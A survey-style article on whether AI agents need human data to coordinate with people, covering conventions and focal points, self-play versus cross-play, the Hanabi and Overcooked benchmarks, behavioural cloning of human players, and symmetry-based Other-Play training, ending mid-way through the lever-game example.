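# Whether AI agents need human data to coordinate with humans

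## The coordination problem and what counts as human data

Research on human-AI coordination concerns artificial agents that must work with people towards a shared goal without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Many coordination problems resemble that of two drivers who approach each other in a country with no traffic rules and must each choose the left or right side of the road. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right, but may crash if they choose differently. Someone who studied the road, the cars and the harm a collision would cause could work out that the drivers need to make the same choice, but not which side the local people use.

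An agent that practises only with copies of itself can settle on driving on either side of the road. Researchers disagree about how to prepare such an agent for a human partner. Some try to get human-compatible behaviour from the task alone by discouraging arbitrary choices during training, having the agent read a partner's actions literally, or varying its training partners and tasks. Others use records of what people did, either as training material or as a standard, and penalise the agent for departing from it. They disagree partly about how much of human behaviour is arbitrary convention, like the side of the road people drive on, and partly about what counts as information from people, since such information can get into an agent by several routes.

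### Playing with copies, with strangers and with people

The drivers face a common-payoff game. *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009), the textbook that supplies the example, defines this as a game in which every combination of actions $a$ gives all players the same payoff, so $u_i(a) = u_j(a)$ for every pair of players $i$ and $j$. Both drivers receive 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so their only difficulty is choosing actions that match.

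An agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. A policy is a best response to a partner if no other policy scores higher with that partner. Two players' policies form a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. The drivers are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. They are also in equilibrium if each tosses a coin to choose a side, but then they match only half the time.

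In self-play, one learning process controls both players and looks for the pair of policies with the highest average score, $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Cross-play pairs the first player's policy from training run A with the second player's policy from a separate run B, and measures their average score, $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$. In the drivers' game, every successful self-play run scores 1 with itself. If half the runs end up on each side, two runs drawn at random score 1/2 together on average.

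The same gap does little harm in chess or Go. These are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) points out that equilibria in such games are interchangeable: a player can use its strategy from one equilibrium against an opponent using a strategy from another and lose nothing. An opponent's mistakes only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts competition with cooperation using two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the agent aims for 8, but the human takes the wrong branch and both get 1, the worst possible result.

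Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use "zero-shot coordination" in both a loose and a strict sense. In the loose sense, an agent cooperates with a partner it never met in training, such as a human. In the strict sense, several designers agree on a learning method but cannot agree on strategies; each trains an agent alone, and the agents then play together with no time to adjust. The strict problem assumes that the partner was trained by the same method, which is not true of people. A high score on the strict test is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with people until someone tests that directly. The strict sense has also proved hard to define. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, formalised the version in which players share an algorithm but no labels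 for actions and observations, and concluded that their formal problem did not capture what researchers wanted from the idea.

Ad hoc teamwork is broader than zero-shot coordination. The partners may be of any origin, and the agent typically learns about them while playing. A standard example is a robot that joins an existing football team. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that researchers commonly treat ad hoc teamwork as the next step once zero-shot performance improves. Cooperation with people is a form of ad hoc teamwork, whichever term an experiment uses.

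### Conventions and focal points

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis set out to explain how people can follow conventions of language that nobody ever agreed on. He started with coordination problems, such as two people rowing a boat in rhythm, or two callers deciding who should ring back after the line drops. In a coordination problem, the agents' interests mostly coincide, and at least two outcomes are stable in a strong sense. In each of these outcomes, nobody would have been better off if any one person, themselves included, had acted differently, and each agent strictly prefers the outcome to any other they could have reached by changing only their own action.

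A convention is a standing solution to a problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's definition in full. A regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention if and only if five things hold:

1. Everyone conforms to R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
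4. Everyone prefers that all conform to R, provided at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would prefer that all conform to some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, provided at least all but one conformed to that.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary. For most purposes in human-AI coordination, it is enough to define a convention as a regularity that solves a coordination problem where another regularity would have worked as well if everyone had followed it.

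Philosophers have disputed nearly every clause, but the objection that matters most here concerns arbitrariness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree. O'Connor measures it by how likely a given solution was to emerge, and she expects almost everything to be at least slightly conventional. On that view, human habits can't be sorted into those an agent could derive from the task and those it must learn from people. Nearly any population would develop some of these habits, others will be close to chance, and many will lie in between.

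Without an existing convention, people can try to reach the same equilibrium by replicating each other's reasoning, but the reasoning each person tries to replicate includes an attempt to replicate their own. Lewis diagrams these layers of reasoning. At each layer, the argument needs a premise about what the other person expects, and thinking longer adds more layers but doesn't supply that premise.

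Lewis drew on *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which Thomas Schelling (1980) had already suggested where the premise comes from. Most situations offer what he called a focal point, an option that each person expects the other to find obvious. He gave puzzles to an "unscientific sample of respondents", who won only by giving the same answer as their partners without communicating. The table compares some of his results with the chance of matching one respondent by picking at random.

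| Puzzle | Most common answer | Respondents who gave it | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 | 1 in 2 |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 | 1 in 16 |
| Vote for the winner of a second ballot with five candidates | The leader of the first ballot, by 29 votes to 28 | 20 of 22 | 1 in 5 |
| Split 100 dollars into piles A and B | Fifty-fifty | 36 of 41 | 1 in 101, in whole dollars |
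| Name any sum of money | One million dollars | 12 of 41 | No fixed number of options |

When Schelling asked people to choose a place and time to meet a stranger in New York, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He noted that his sample lived in New Haven, Connecticut, which may explain why so many chose the station.

An outsider could work out some of these answers more easily than others. The ballot leader and the even split stand out in the statement of the puzzle, but the upper left square doesn't. Rotations and reflections of a four-by-four grid sort its squares into four corners, four central squares and eight others along the edges, and the squares within each group are geometrically equivalent. Someone who had only the grid could at best narrow the choice to four squares, and would then match a partner who had narrowed it to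 the same four one time in four. A player who knew how these respondents tend to answer would tick the upper left corner and match 59 per cent of them. Presumably they favoured that corner because they read from the top left, though Schelling didn't test this.

Schelling stressed that prominence depends on "time and place and who the people are". Hu and colleagues accept this, so they set focal points aside, because focal points come from labels that mean something to people with a shared past, and strict zero-shot coordination assumes there are no such labels.

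### How much information is missing

Suppose that $n$ conventions are equally good, that a person follows one of them, and that an agent knows nothing to tell them apart. From the agent's side each has probability $1/n$ of being the person's. Let the agent choose option $i$ with probability $q_i$. Its chance of matching is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n},$$

because the $q_i$ add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on the $q_i$ at all, so no amount of practice or computation improves it. What would improve it is $\log_2 n$ bits about people, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The side of the road takes one bit and a square in the grid takes four.

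If a task contains $k$ separate two-way conventions, an agent has a $1/2^k$ chance of getting them all right by guessing, and it needs $k$ bits of information to know them all. With ten conventions, the chance is 1 in 1,024, and the ten missing bits are less information than two letters of ordinary computer text take up. So an agent can badly need human information but only a very small amount of it. The bits are a lower bound, however. A learning algorithm that has to extract them from recordings of people, mixed with their mistakes and differences in skill, may need far more data.

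The calculation also assumes that people agree with one another. In the coin puzzle, six respondents said tails, so an agent that knew only the totals would say heads and match its partner 86 per cent of the time. About 0.6 bits of the original one bit of uncertainty about the partner's answer would remain, and only information about that individual could remove it.

None of this applies when the options are unequal. Lewis gives a version of the meeting problem in which both people like one of three places best, so two sensible strangers who know each other's tastes can go there. An option can even stand out by being worse, provided it is the only one of its kind. If $m$ identical options pay 1 each and a single odd one pays $b$, a player who picks among the identical ones can expect $1/m$, while two players who both recognize the odd one as the way to coordinate get $b$, so the odd option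 is better whenever $b$ exceeds $1/m$. The "lever game" that Hu and colleagues use to introduce their training method relies on this. Schelling saw people reason the same way on a map with one house and many crossroads. All eleven people who chose the house met there, while the four who chose crossroads each picked a different one.

The penalty for failing to match can also determine which option players choose. In one of Lewis's examples, meeting at the first option has a payoff of 3 and going there alone has a payoff of −26, while meeting at the second has a payoff of 1 and going there alone has a payoff of 0. The first option is the better choice only for a player who is more than 90 per cent sure that the partner will choose it too. If the partner is equally likely to choose either, the average payoff is −11.5 for the first option and 0.5 for the second, so two players with no information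 about each other both have reason to choose the second.

The case for doing without human data is strongest where payoffs and costs single out an option, because an agent can find that option from the rules. The agent must still assume that the person reasons the same way, and four of Schelling's fifteen map-readers did not. Where the options are alike, removing the agent's arbitrary habits leaves it with nothing to replace them. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* criticizes existing methods on this point, stating that suppressing arbitrary conventions "does not by itself determine what the agents should coordinate around".

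### Two test games: Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the experimental work uses two cooperative games. Hanabi is a card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. As Bard and colleagues describe it, the deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. Players hold five cards each in games of two or three players, and four each in larger games. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5.

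On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out every card in one teammate's hand that has it, which uses up one of eight shared information tokens. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card is added to its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise the group loses one of its three lives. Completing a stack also recovers a token. Players draw a new card after a play or a discard, and once someone has drawn the last card, each player gets one more turn. The group scores a point for every card on the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all three lives.

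Tokens are too scarce for players to describe every useful card in full, so good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content. Pointing out a teammate's single red card officially reveals only its colour, but the teammate may still play it at once, reasoning that there was little other reason to mention it. In a more elaborate move, the "finesse", one player gives a hint that will lead a teammate to play a card too early. The player whose turn falls in between sees the mistake coming, concludes that he must hold the missing card, and plays it first.

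Bard and colleagues observe that even in their first game of Hanabi, beginners hint at playable cards and play cards they can only partly identify. That suggests some of these habits follow from the game. But beginners already have experience talking to people, so the observation doesn't settle whether an agent without that experience would do the same. Work from 2026 has since measured which human Hanabi conventions agents find by themselves.

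Hanabi's rules also allow private codes. Swapping red and blue throughout the deck doesn't change the game, and the five colours allow 120 such relabellings. A relabelling of a task's states, actions or observations that leaves the task unchanged is called a symmetry. Hanabi's numbers can't be swapped this way, because a 1 must be played before a 2.

The other game is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked* that Carroll and colleagues built for research. Two cooks share a small kitchen that both can see in full. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. The team earns 20 points per soup. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of them. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) specifies that if both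 cooks head for the same square, neither moves.

The original study used five kitchens, and many later experiments reuse them. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is better placed to do a different job. In Coordination Ring, both must travel around a loop, which resembles the drivers' problem. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across a counter works better than carrying them around it. Some later versions add tomatoes and a list of orders. Nothing is hidden in Overcooked, so its conventions concern movement and the division of labour, while those in Hanabi mostly concern what a move means.

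### How human information gets in

The most direct approach is to use recorded play. Carroll and colleagues collected about 16 games played by pairs of humans for each kitchen, some 18,000 time steps. They then used behavioural cloning, which is supervised training of a policy to predict the action a person took in each situation, and trained a second agent by trial and error with the cloned policy as its partner. Other researchers penalise the new agent for departing from a cloned policy.

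Human data can also enter through testing. Carroll and colleagues used half of their recordings to build a human proxy, a model fitted to human play that stands in for people. They kept that half separate so that the partner in the test differed from the partner in training. An agent learns nothing from a proxy used only once, at the end. But if a team trains twenty agents without human data and keeps the one that scores best with the proxy, that choice carries information about people. It carries at most $\log_2 20$, or 4.3 bits, which would be enough to settle four conventions with two options each. The proxy can also be wrong about people. In two of the five kitchens, these models scored well below an average human when paired with themselves, and the researchers added a rule that made a stuck model take a random action.

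Designers can build what they know into an agent without recording anyone. Hu and colleagues assume that the agent receives a list of the task's symmetries, which is knowledge about the task, although someone has to decide which labels to ignore. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) uses knowledge that is more plainly about people. In one of its kitchens, cooks can make onion soup or tomato soup. An agent trained with a varied set of competent simulated partners ignored a human who was gathering tomatoes, and spoiled the soup by adding onions. The paper proposes training with simulated partners that have preferences, including ones that lower the score. This requires no recordings of play, but the idea that a cook might dislike onions comes from knowing people. Such an agent is still customarily called data-free, a term that covers any agent trained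 without recorded human behaviour, whatever its designers knew about people when they chose its rewards, symmetries and tasks.

Language models make that boundary harder to draw. Their training text contains traffic laws, etiquette and recipes, and it may well contain strategy guides written by Hanabi players. An agent built on such a model may have been trained on an explanation of the finesse without being trained on any recorded games. The text is a record of human behaviour, though not of people doing the task, so a comparison between "data-free" agents and others should not count a language model as data-free.

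The remaining route is to learn from the current partner. *CooT* (2025) trains a neural network to coordinate "in context", from what it observes of its current partner. This can help a lot when a game repeats. Suppose a person keeps to one of $n$ equally good options for $T$ rounds. An agent that guesses at random each round matches the person in $T/n$ rounds on average. If it instead copies the person's first move from the second round onward, it matches in $1/n + (T-1)$ rounds on average. For two options and ten rounds, that means 9.5 matches instead of 5. The gain depends on the person repeating the same choice. If there are two options and both sides copy each other's last move after a mismatch, they swap choices and mismatch again.

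## 2018–2019: self-play agents fail with people, and human data helps

By 2018, Go programs trained by playing against themselves could beat human champions. They didn't need a model of human opponents because an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game won't lose on average to any opponent. In a cooperative game, an equilibrium policy can still do badly with a partner who plays differently from the ones it trained with. To address this, two early studies gave the agent some recorded behaviour of the partners it would later meet, first from other artificial agents and then from people.

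### Why equilibrium protects a Go player and not a teammate

Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's payoff in a two-player zero-sum game when the players use policies $x$ and $y$. The second player receives $-u(x, y)$, and so wants $u$ to be as low as possible. If $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium, then $y$ is a best response to $x$, which means that no other policy $z$ would push the first player's payoff any lower:

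$$u(x, z) \ge u(x, y) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

The first player can therefore count on at least the equilibrium payoff, whoever the opponent is. The same reasoning explains why such equilibria are interchangeable. If $(x', y')$ is another equilibrium, then

$$u(x, y) \ge u(x', y) \ge u(x', y') \ge u(x, y') \ge u(x, y).$$

Each inequality holds because neither player can gain by unilaterally leaving an equilibrium. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) note in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* that if self-play converges, it converges to an equilibrium. A fully converged Go policy therefore can't be exploited, even by a champion it has never played.

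In a common-payoff game, both players want $u$ to be high. If $y$ is a best response to $x$, the inequality reverses to $u(x, z) \le u(x, y)$. The agent's score with its training partner is therefore the highest it can get with any partner, and the equilibrium condition doesn't limit how much lower the score can be with a different one. In the drivers' game, it falls from 1 to 0.

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Bard and colleagues describe one in Hanabi in which players give hints with no intended message and their teammates ignore the hints. No player gains by changing alone, because teammates would ignore a more careful hint and the hints they give carry no message. An agent can get stuck in such an equilibrium even when it plays only with a copy of itself.

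Mixed teams of people and self-play agents had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag. These results looked like counterexamples, but Carroll and colleagues suspected that the teams won through the agents' individual skill, without much coordination.

### Hanabi agents that can't play with each other

Bard and colleagues trained two kinds of Hanabi agent by self-play. ACHA learned from more than 20 billion steps of play, and Rainbow from 100 million. In the two-player game, the best ACHA agent averaged 22.73 points out of 25 with itself, and the best Rainbow agent averaged 20.64. SmartBot, a good hand-written program, averaged 22.99. The agents did much worse in larger groups. With five players, ACHA averaged 16.80, while the best hand-written program averaged 24.89.

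The researchers then paired ten ACHA agents from separate training runs and the best Rainbow agent with one another, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Each agent scored about 20 or more when playing with itself, but scores dropped sharply with other partners, and some agents scored essentially zero with everyone else. Four-player teams made up of one agent and three copies of another also did badly.

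The agents had learned different codes. In one ACHA run, a hint of any colour tended to mean that the teammate could discard its fourth card, and the teammate did so on its next move 37 to 45 per cent of the time. In another run, each colour indicated which card to play. An agent from the second run that receives a colour hint from the first agent will therefore play a card that the first agent did not mean to recommend. Three such mistakes reduce the score to zero, so a partial misunderstanding can score as badly as a total one. Bard and colleagues say that this scoring rule had a considerable effect on their mixed teams.

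Separate Rainbow runs, however, arrived at nearly the same code, in which most hints named a number and usually meant that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest that Rainbow had few strategies to choose from because it remembered only the last action. Agents from different runs would presumably cooperate well, but only because they share a design. That is no reason to expect people to use the same code, and no people took part in the experiment.

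Ordinary self-play produces the same gap in Overcooked. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports average scores from ten training runs of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm:

| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 14% |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 20% |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 74% |

The loss is greatest in the two kitchens where the cooks share a circuit and have to agree on how to get round it.

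### Using a few observations to pick a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that the agent is about to join a group that already has a stable convention. It can practise in a simulator without limit, but it sees only a small dataset from the group, in which each entry records a situation $s$ and the action $a$ that a member took in it. That is too little data to copy a whole policy from. But if the group is in equilibrium, the agent only has to work out which equilibrium, and there are far fewer equilibria than policies. In a very small game, it could list them all and choose the one that makes the recorded actions most likely. In larger games the list is too long, so the researchers use self-play to search for an equilibrium and the data to guide the search.

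They call the method observationally augmented self-play. Agent $i$ adjusts its policy $\pi_i$ to lower the loss

$$L_i = -\hat{R}_i - \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log \pi_i(a_k \mid s_k).$$

The first term is the negative of $\hat{R}_i$, the agent's estimated reward from playing with the other simulated agents. The sum is the log-probability that the policy gives to the $n$ recorded actions for agent $i$'s position in the group. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the recordings count. Each update moves the policy partly towards a higher reward and partly towards the group's recorded actions. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, but with its definition of the first term, lowering the loss would then make the recorded actions less likely.)

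Forcing the agents to take the recorded actions can create equilibria that the real game doesn't have. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent who chose the same. Normally, the only stable outcomes in which each agent makes a definite choice are all A and all B. If one agent must always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and none of them has a reason to switch. A penalty can in theory have the same effect, so Lerer and Peysakhovich recommend shrinking $\lambda$ towards zero during training, although a fixed value caused no visible problems in their tests.

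The paper's theorem concerns a simpler learning process in a two-player game. The players start from some policy and take turns replacing their policy with a best response to the other's. The basin of attraction of an equilibrium $A$ is the set of starting policies from which this process ends at $A$. The data change only the starting policy, replacing its action with the recorded one wherever a recording exists. The theorem assumes that the process always converges, and that when one player's policy moves closer to $A$, the other's best response never moves further from $A$. Under these conditions, data from $A$ never shrink its basin, and at least one possible observation enlarges it.

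The proof follows the process step by step. An overwritten policy is at least as close to $A$ as the original, so by the second condition every later best response is at least as close as its counterpart in the original process. If the original process would have reached $A$, the new one therefore does too. To show that some observation helps, the researchers start from a policy outside the basin and correct it one situation at a time until it equals $A$. One of these corrections must move the policy into the basin, and a recording of that situation would have had the same effect.

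The theorem guarantees better odds of reaching the right equilibrium, but the odds can still be poor. Suppose two drivers meet at ten unconnected junctions and only need to choose the same side at each one. The best response to any policy is to copy it, so a random start ends in the local convention at all ten junctions with probability 1 in 1,024. Recording the convention at three junctions raises this to 1 in 128. The other seven are still left to chance, because nothing learned at one junction applies to the next. On connected roads, a few observations can determine the whole convention, because a car that keeps left through one junction arrives at the next on the left. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) says that starting from such data "can only improve" the chance of learning the right policy. The theorem supports this only for games that meet its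 conditions, and it doesn't cover neural networks trained on the combined loss.

The evidence comes from three experiments. In one, a traffic game, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across twenty training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. The researchers then placed a newly trained agent among nine that already shared a convention. Twenty observations, two from each of ten drivers, were enough to guide it to the side the others used. An agent trained only to copy those observations did not learn to drive competently.

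In the next experiment, a speaker who knew which of three landmarks was the goal had 20 symbols for directing a listener to it. Giving each landmark its own symbol allows $20 \times 19 \times 18 = 6{,}840$ languages, so choosing among them takes about 12.7 bits. Cloning worked for the speaker, who only has to attach a symbol to each landmark, but failed badly for the listener, who also has to learn to move to the right place. Augmented self-play, by contrast, reached high scores with relatively few observations.

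In the third game, a version of the Stag Hunt, two agents could collect plants worth 1 point each or step on a stag together for 5 points each. Hunting alone earned nothing, and plain self-play never reached the better equilibrium, joint hunting. The researchers changed the payoffs to produce agents that hunted, recorded their play, and trained new agents in the original game with the recordings. With a moderate amount of data, the new agents often learned to hunt, and they scored almost as much as two hunters trained together.

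The recorded partners in these experiments were all artificial agents that had already converged. People make mistakes, vary in skill and may never settle into an equilibrium, so Carroll and colleagues objected to the equilibrium assumption. They used human data in a different way.

### Training a best response to a human clone

Carroll and colleagues first recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They dropped games that ended early and games in which a pair scored below roughly what one person could achieve alone, so they built their human models without the weakest pairs. This left 16 games in Cramped Room, 17 in Asymmetric Advantages, 16 in Coordination Ring, 12 in Forced Coordination and 15 in Counter Circuit, each about 1,200 time steps long.

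For each kitchen, the researchers split the games at random into two groups and cloned a policy from each. Each clone is a small neural network trained to minimize the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recordings. With so few games, a network trained on raw pictures of the kitchen would have generalized poorly, so the researchers described each situation by 64 hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest onion and which pots were full. One clone, $\pi_{BC}$, became the training partner, and the other served as the human proxy in the tests. The researchers trained five versions of each and picked pairs in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training partner, because they expected real people to play better than their clones.

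They then trained a human-aware agent to find the best response to the clone,

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \pi_{BC}).$$

The clone never changes, so the agent can treat it as part of the environment and train with ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning. But in most kitchens, an agent that started with a competent clone learned to let the clone do the cooking. The researchers therefore began with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the clone. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can score alone.

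For comparison, they trained agents by self-play and by population-based training, in which three agents practise with one another and a mutated copy of the best regularly replaces the worst. They also used the training clone itself as an agent. They trained a "gold standard" agent with the test proxy to show how well an agent could do with an exact model of its partner.

In games of 400 time steps, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower with the proxy than with copies of themselves, and they struggled even to match the clone. The human-aware agent beat both and came closer to the gold standard. The gold-standard agent did much better with the same partner, so the proxy's clumsiness can't fully explain the self-play agents' low scores.

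### The test with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, again through Mechanical Turk, and gave each of them one type of agent as a partner in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent did better than both self-play methods in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the two in the others. The researchers' account of how this varied depends largely on how well the clone had worked:

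| Kitchen | Clone paired with itself | Human-aware agent with real people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Mostly close to an average human | Beat both self-play methods and pairs of humans |
| Coordination Ring | Mostly close to an average human | Beat both self-play methods and pairs of humans |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Mostly close to an average human | Beat both, and pairs of humans, in one of the two positions; in the other, training had gone badly |
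| Forced Coordination | Well below an average human | Less successful |
| Counter Circuit | Well below an average human | Less successful |

Across all kitchens, the type of agent had a significant effect on the score ($F(2, 224) = 6.49$, $p < .01$), and the human-aware agent did significantly better than agents trained by self-play ($p = .01$) and population-based training ($p < .01$). The researchers left 41 of at most 300 games out of this analysis. In some of these the person did nothing or the recording was too short, but in many the person ignored the cooking and got in the agent's way, perhaps to see what it would do. When they put the uncooperative games back in, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p = .06$), but the advantage over population-based training remained significant. They reported $p < .01$ for the overall effect in this second analysis, but $F(2,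 250) = 4.10$ corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

Judging by the 224 in the first statistic, the test also seems to have counted games as independent, although each person contributed up to five. That would overstate the strength of evidence from 60 people. In the reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer pointed out that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly separate in only two kitchens. Another noted that participants seemed to play the kitchens in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the differences between kitchens. This is less of a problem for comparing agents, because everyone had the same order.

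The advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people adapt and the proxy can't. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always took the same path to deliver a soup, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to get out of the way. This kind of learning helps awkward partners most, but only where the person can predict what the agent will do. In Coordination Ring, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in one direction for any given part of the job, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot, and waited there while the person filled the bottom one. The human-aware agent used both pots, and in Coordination Ring it tended to adapt to the person's route when carrying onions.

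### When the clone is wrong

The agent maximises $J(\pi, \pi_{BC})$, its score with the clone, but the goal is a high $J(\pi, \pi_H)$, its score with a person. If the clone differed from the person at only one time step in a hundred, the chance of getting through 400 steps without a difference would be $0.99^{400}$, or less than 2 per cent. Most of these differences would be harmless, but some would lead to situations that no recording covers, where the clone has little basis for choosing an action.

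Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior that exploits the clone's mistakes, and better training against the same clone makes the agent exploit them more thoroughly. For example, if the clone steps aside whenever the agent walks towards it, the agent learns to walk straight ahead, and then bumps into people who don't move.

Carroll and colleagues saw a severe failure of this kind in a side experiment. Some agents planned ahead using a model of their partner instead of learning by trial and error. A planner did well with the test proxy when its model was that exact proxy. When its model was the training clone, it got caught in loops with the proxy, often for the rest of the game, and scored little or nothing. The researchers had removed all randomness from the players to make planning computationally feasible, which made loops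 harder to escape. Still, both clones, the training one and the proxy, came from the same pool of players in the same kitchen, and they differed enough to make the plan fail.

Among other remedies, the researchers suggested recording people playing with the finished agent and retraining the clone on those games, so that its training data would include the situations the agent creates. Later methods instead penalised the agent for straying from recorded human play.

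Errors in the proxy also affect the test. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* compared clones with the original players in three kitchens, measuring the share of onions and deliveries each cook handled, and found that the clones didn't cover the full range of human behaviour. An agent can therefore score well with such a proxy without having faced some of the ways people divide the work. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) adds that cloned partners make results hard to compare between studies because the clones are trained on little data. It published its own clones so that others could test against the same ones.

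However, researchers still use the recordings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) builds its test proxies from five human games in each of four kitchens and three in Forced Coordination. Averaging scores over thousands of runs with such a proxy can give a very precise measure of how well an agent plays with that proxy, but the result may still be a poor estimate of how well it plays with people in general.

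### Which alternatives the study tested

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. That variety, rather than the clone's basis in human data, may have made the agent better with people. They thought this unlikely because population-based training should also expose an agent to more variety, and a planner can work out a move from any situation, yet both did badly with the proxy. But three agents that had trained together may not differ much, and the planner computed its moves for a partner who played optimally, so neither comparison isolates the effect of variety.

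A direct control would train one agent with the clone and another with an equally random partner that wasn't based on human data. The published comparison has no such control, although one reviewer mentions that the researchers ran an extra experiment with a "noisy optimality condition" during the review. The researchers also proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, which might force it to learn more general habits, perhaps the same ones people have.

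The study gives good reason to think that training with a modest amount of human data works better than plain self-play or co-training a small population, at least in kitchens where the clone is accurate. It could not show that human data was necessary, because it did not test any agent trained to avoid arbitrary conventions or to work with a large, deliberately varied set of partners. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with such a set of partners and uses no human recordings, later outperformed the best response to a clone.

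## From 2020: training agents not to break symmetries arbitrarily

Carroll and colleagues gave their agent a model of people, but in 2020 Hu and colleagues tried to do without one. They noticed that many of the conventions agents develop with their training partners in self-play are arbitrary choices between options that are equivalent under the rules, such as which colour of hint should mean "play". Their method, Other-Play, changes the training so that these choices no longer increase the agents' reward. It uses a list of the task's symmetries and no recordings of people.

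### Training with a relabelled partner

Let $\phi$ be a symmetry, which relabels the task one-to-one. If $P$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ and $R$ gives the reward, then for all states and actions

$$P(\phi(s') \mid \phi(s), \phi(a)) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R(\phi(s'), \phi(a), \phi(s)) = R(s', a, s),$$

and the probabilities of the observations must match in the same way. Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with its goal in the middle. Flipping the room from left to right changes nothing that matters, provided "move left" and "move right" also swap places.

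A symmetry can also act on a policy. In each relabelled situation, the relabelled policy $\phi(\pi)$ takes the relabelled version of the action $\pi$ takes in the original. If $\pi$ hints red to mean "play your newest card", swapping red and blue gives a policy that hints blue to mean the same thing. Both policies score equally well in self-play, so separate training runs can end up with either.

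Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-Play instead maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, all equally likely. The agent practises with a partner that follows the same policy but may have broken each symmetry differently.

This is the same as making the policy do well in a kind of cross-play. Relabelling both players in the same way leaves their score unchanged, so $J(\pi^1, \phi_2(\pi^2)) = J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_1\phi_2(\pi^2))$. If $\phi_2$ is a random symmetry, then $\phi_1\phi_2$ is an equally random one, whatever $\phi_1$ is. Therefore

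$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2 \sim \Phi}\, J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2)).$$

The right-hand side is the average score of two agents from separate runs that found the same policy but labelled it independently.

To train this way, the program draws a random symmetry for each player at the start of each practice game and passes that player's observations and actions through it. In Hanabi, one player may see every red card as green while the other sees it as white. The partner's policy doesn't have to be rewritten, and the rest of the learning algorithm stays the same.

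### The lever game

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. If every lever is worth 1 point, they can only guess, and their expected score is 0.1. Hu and colleagues then reduce one lever's value to 0.9.

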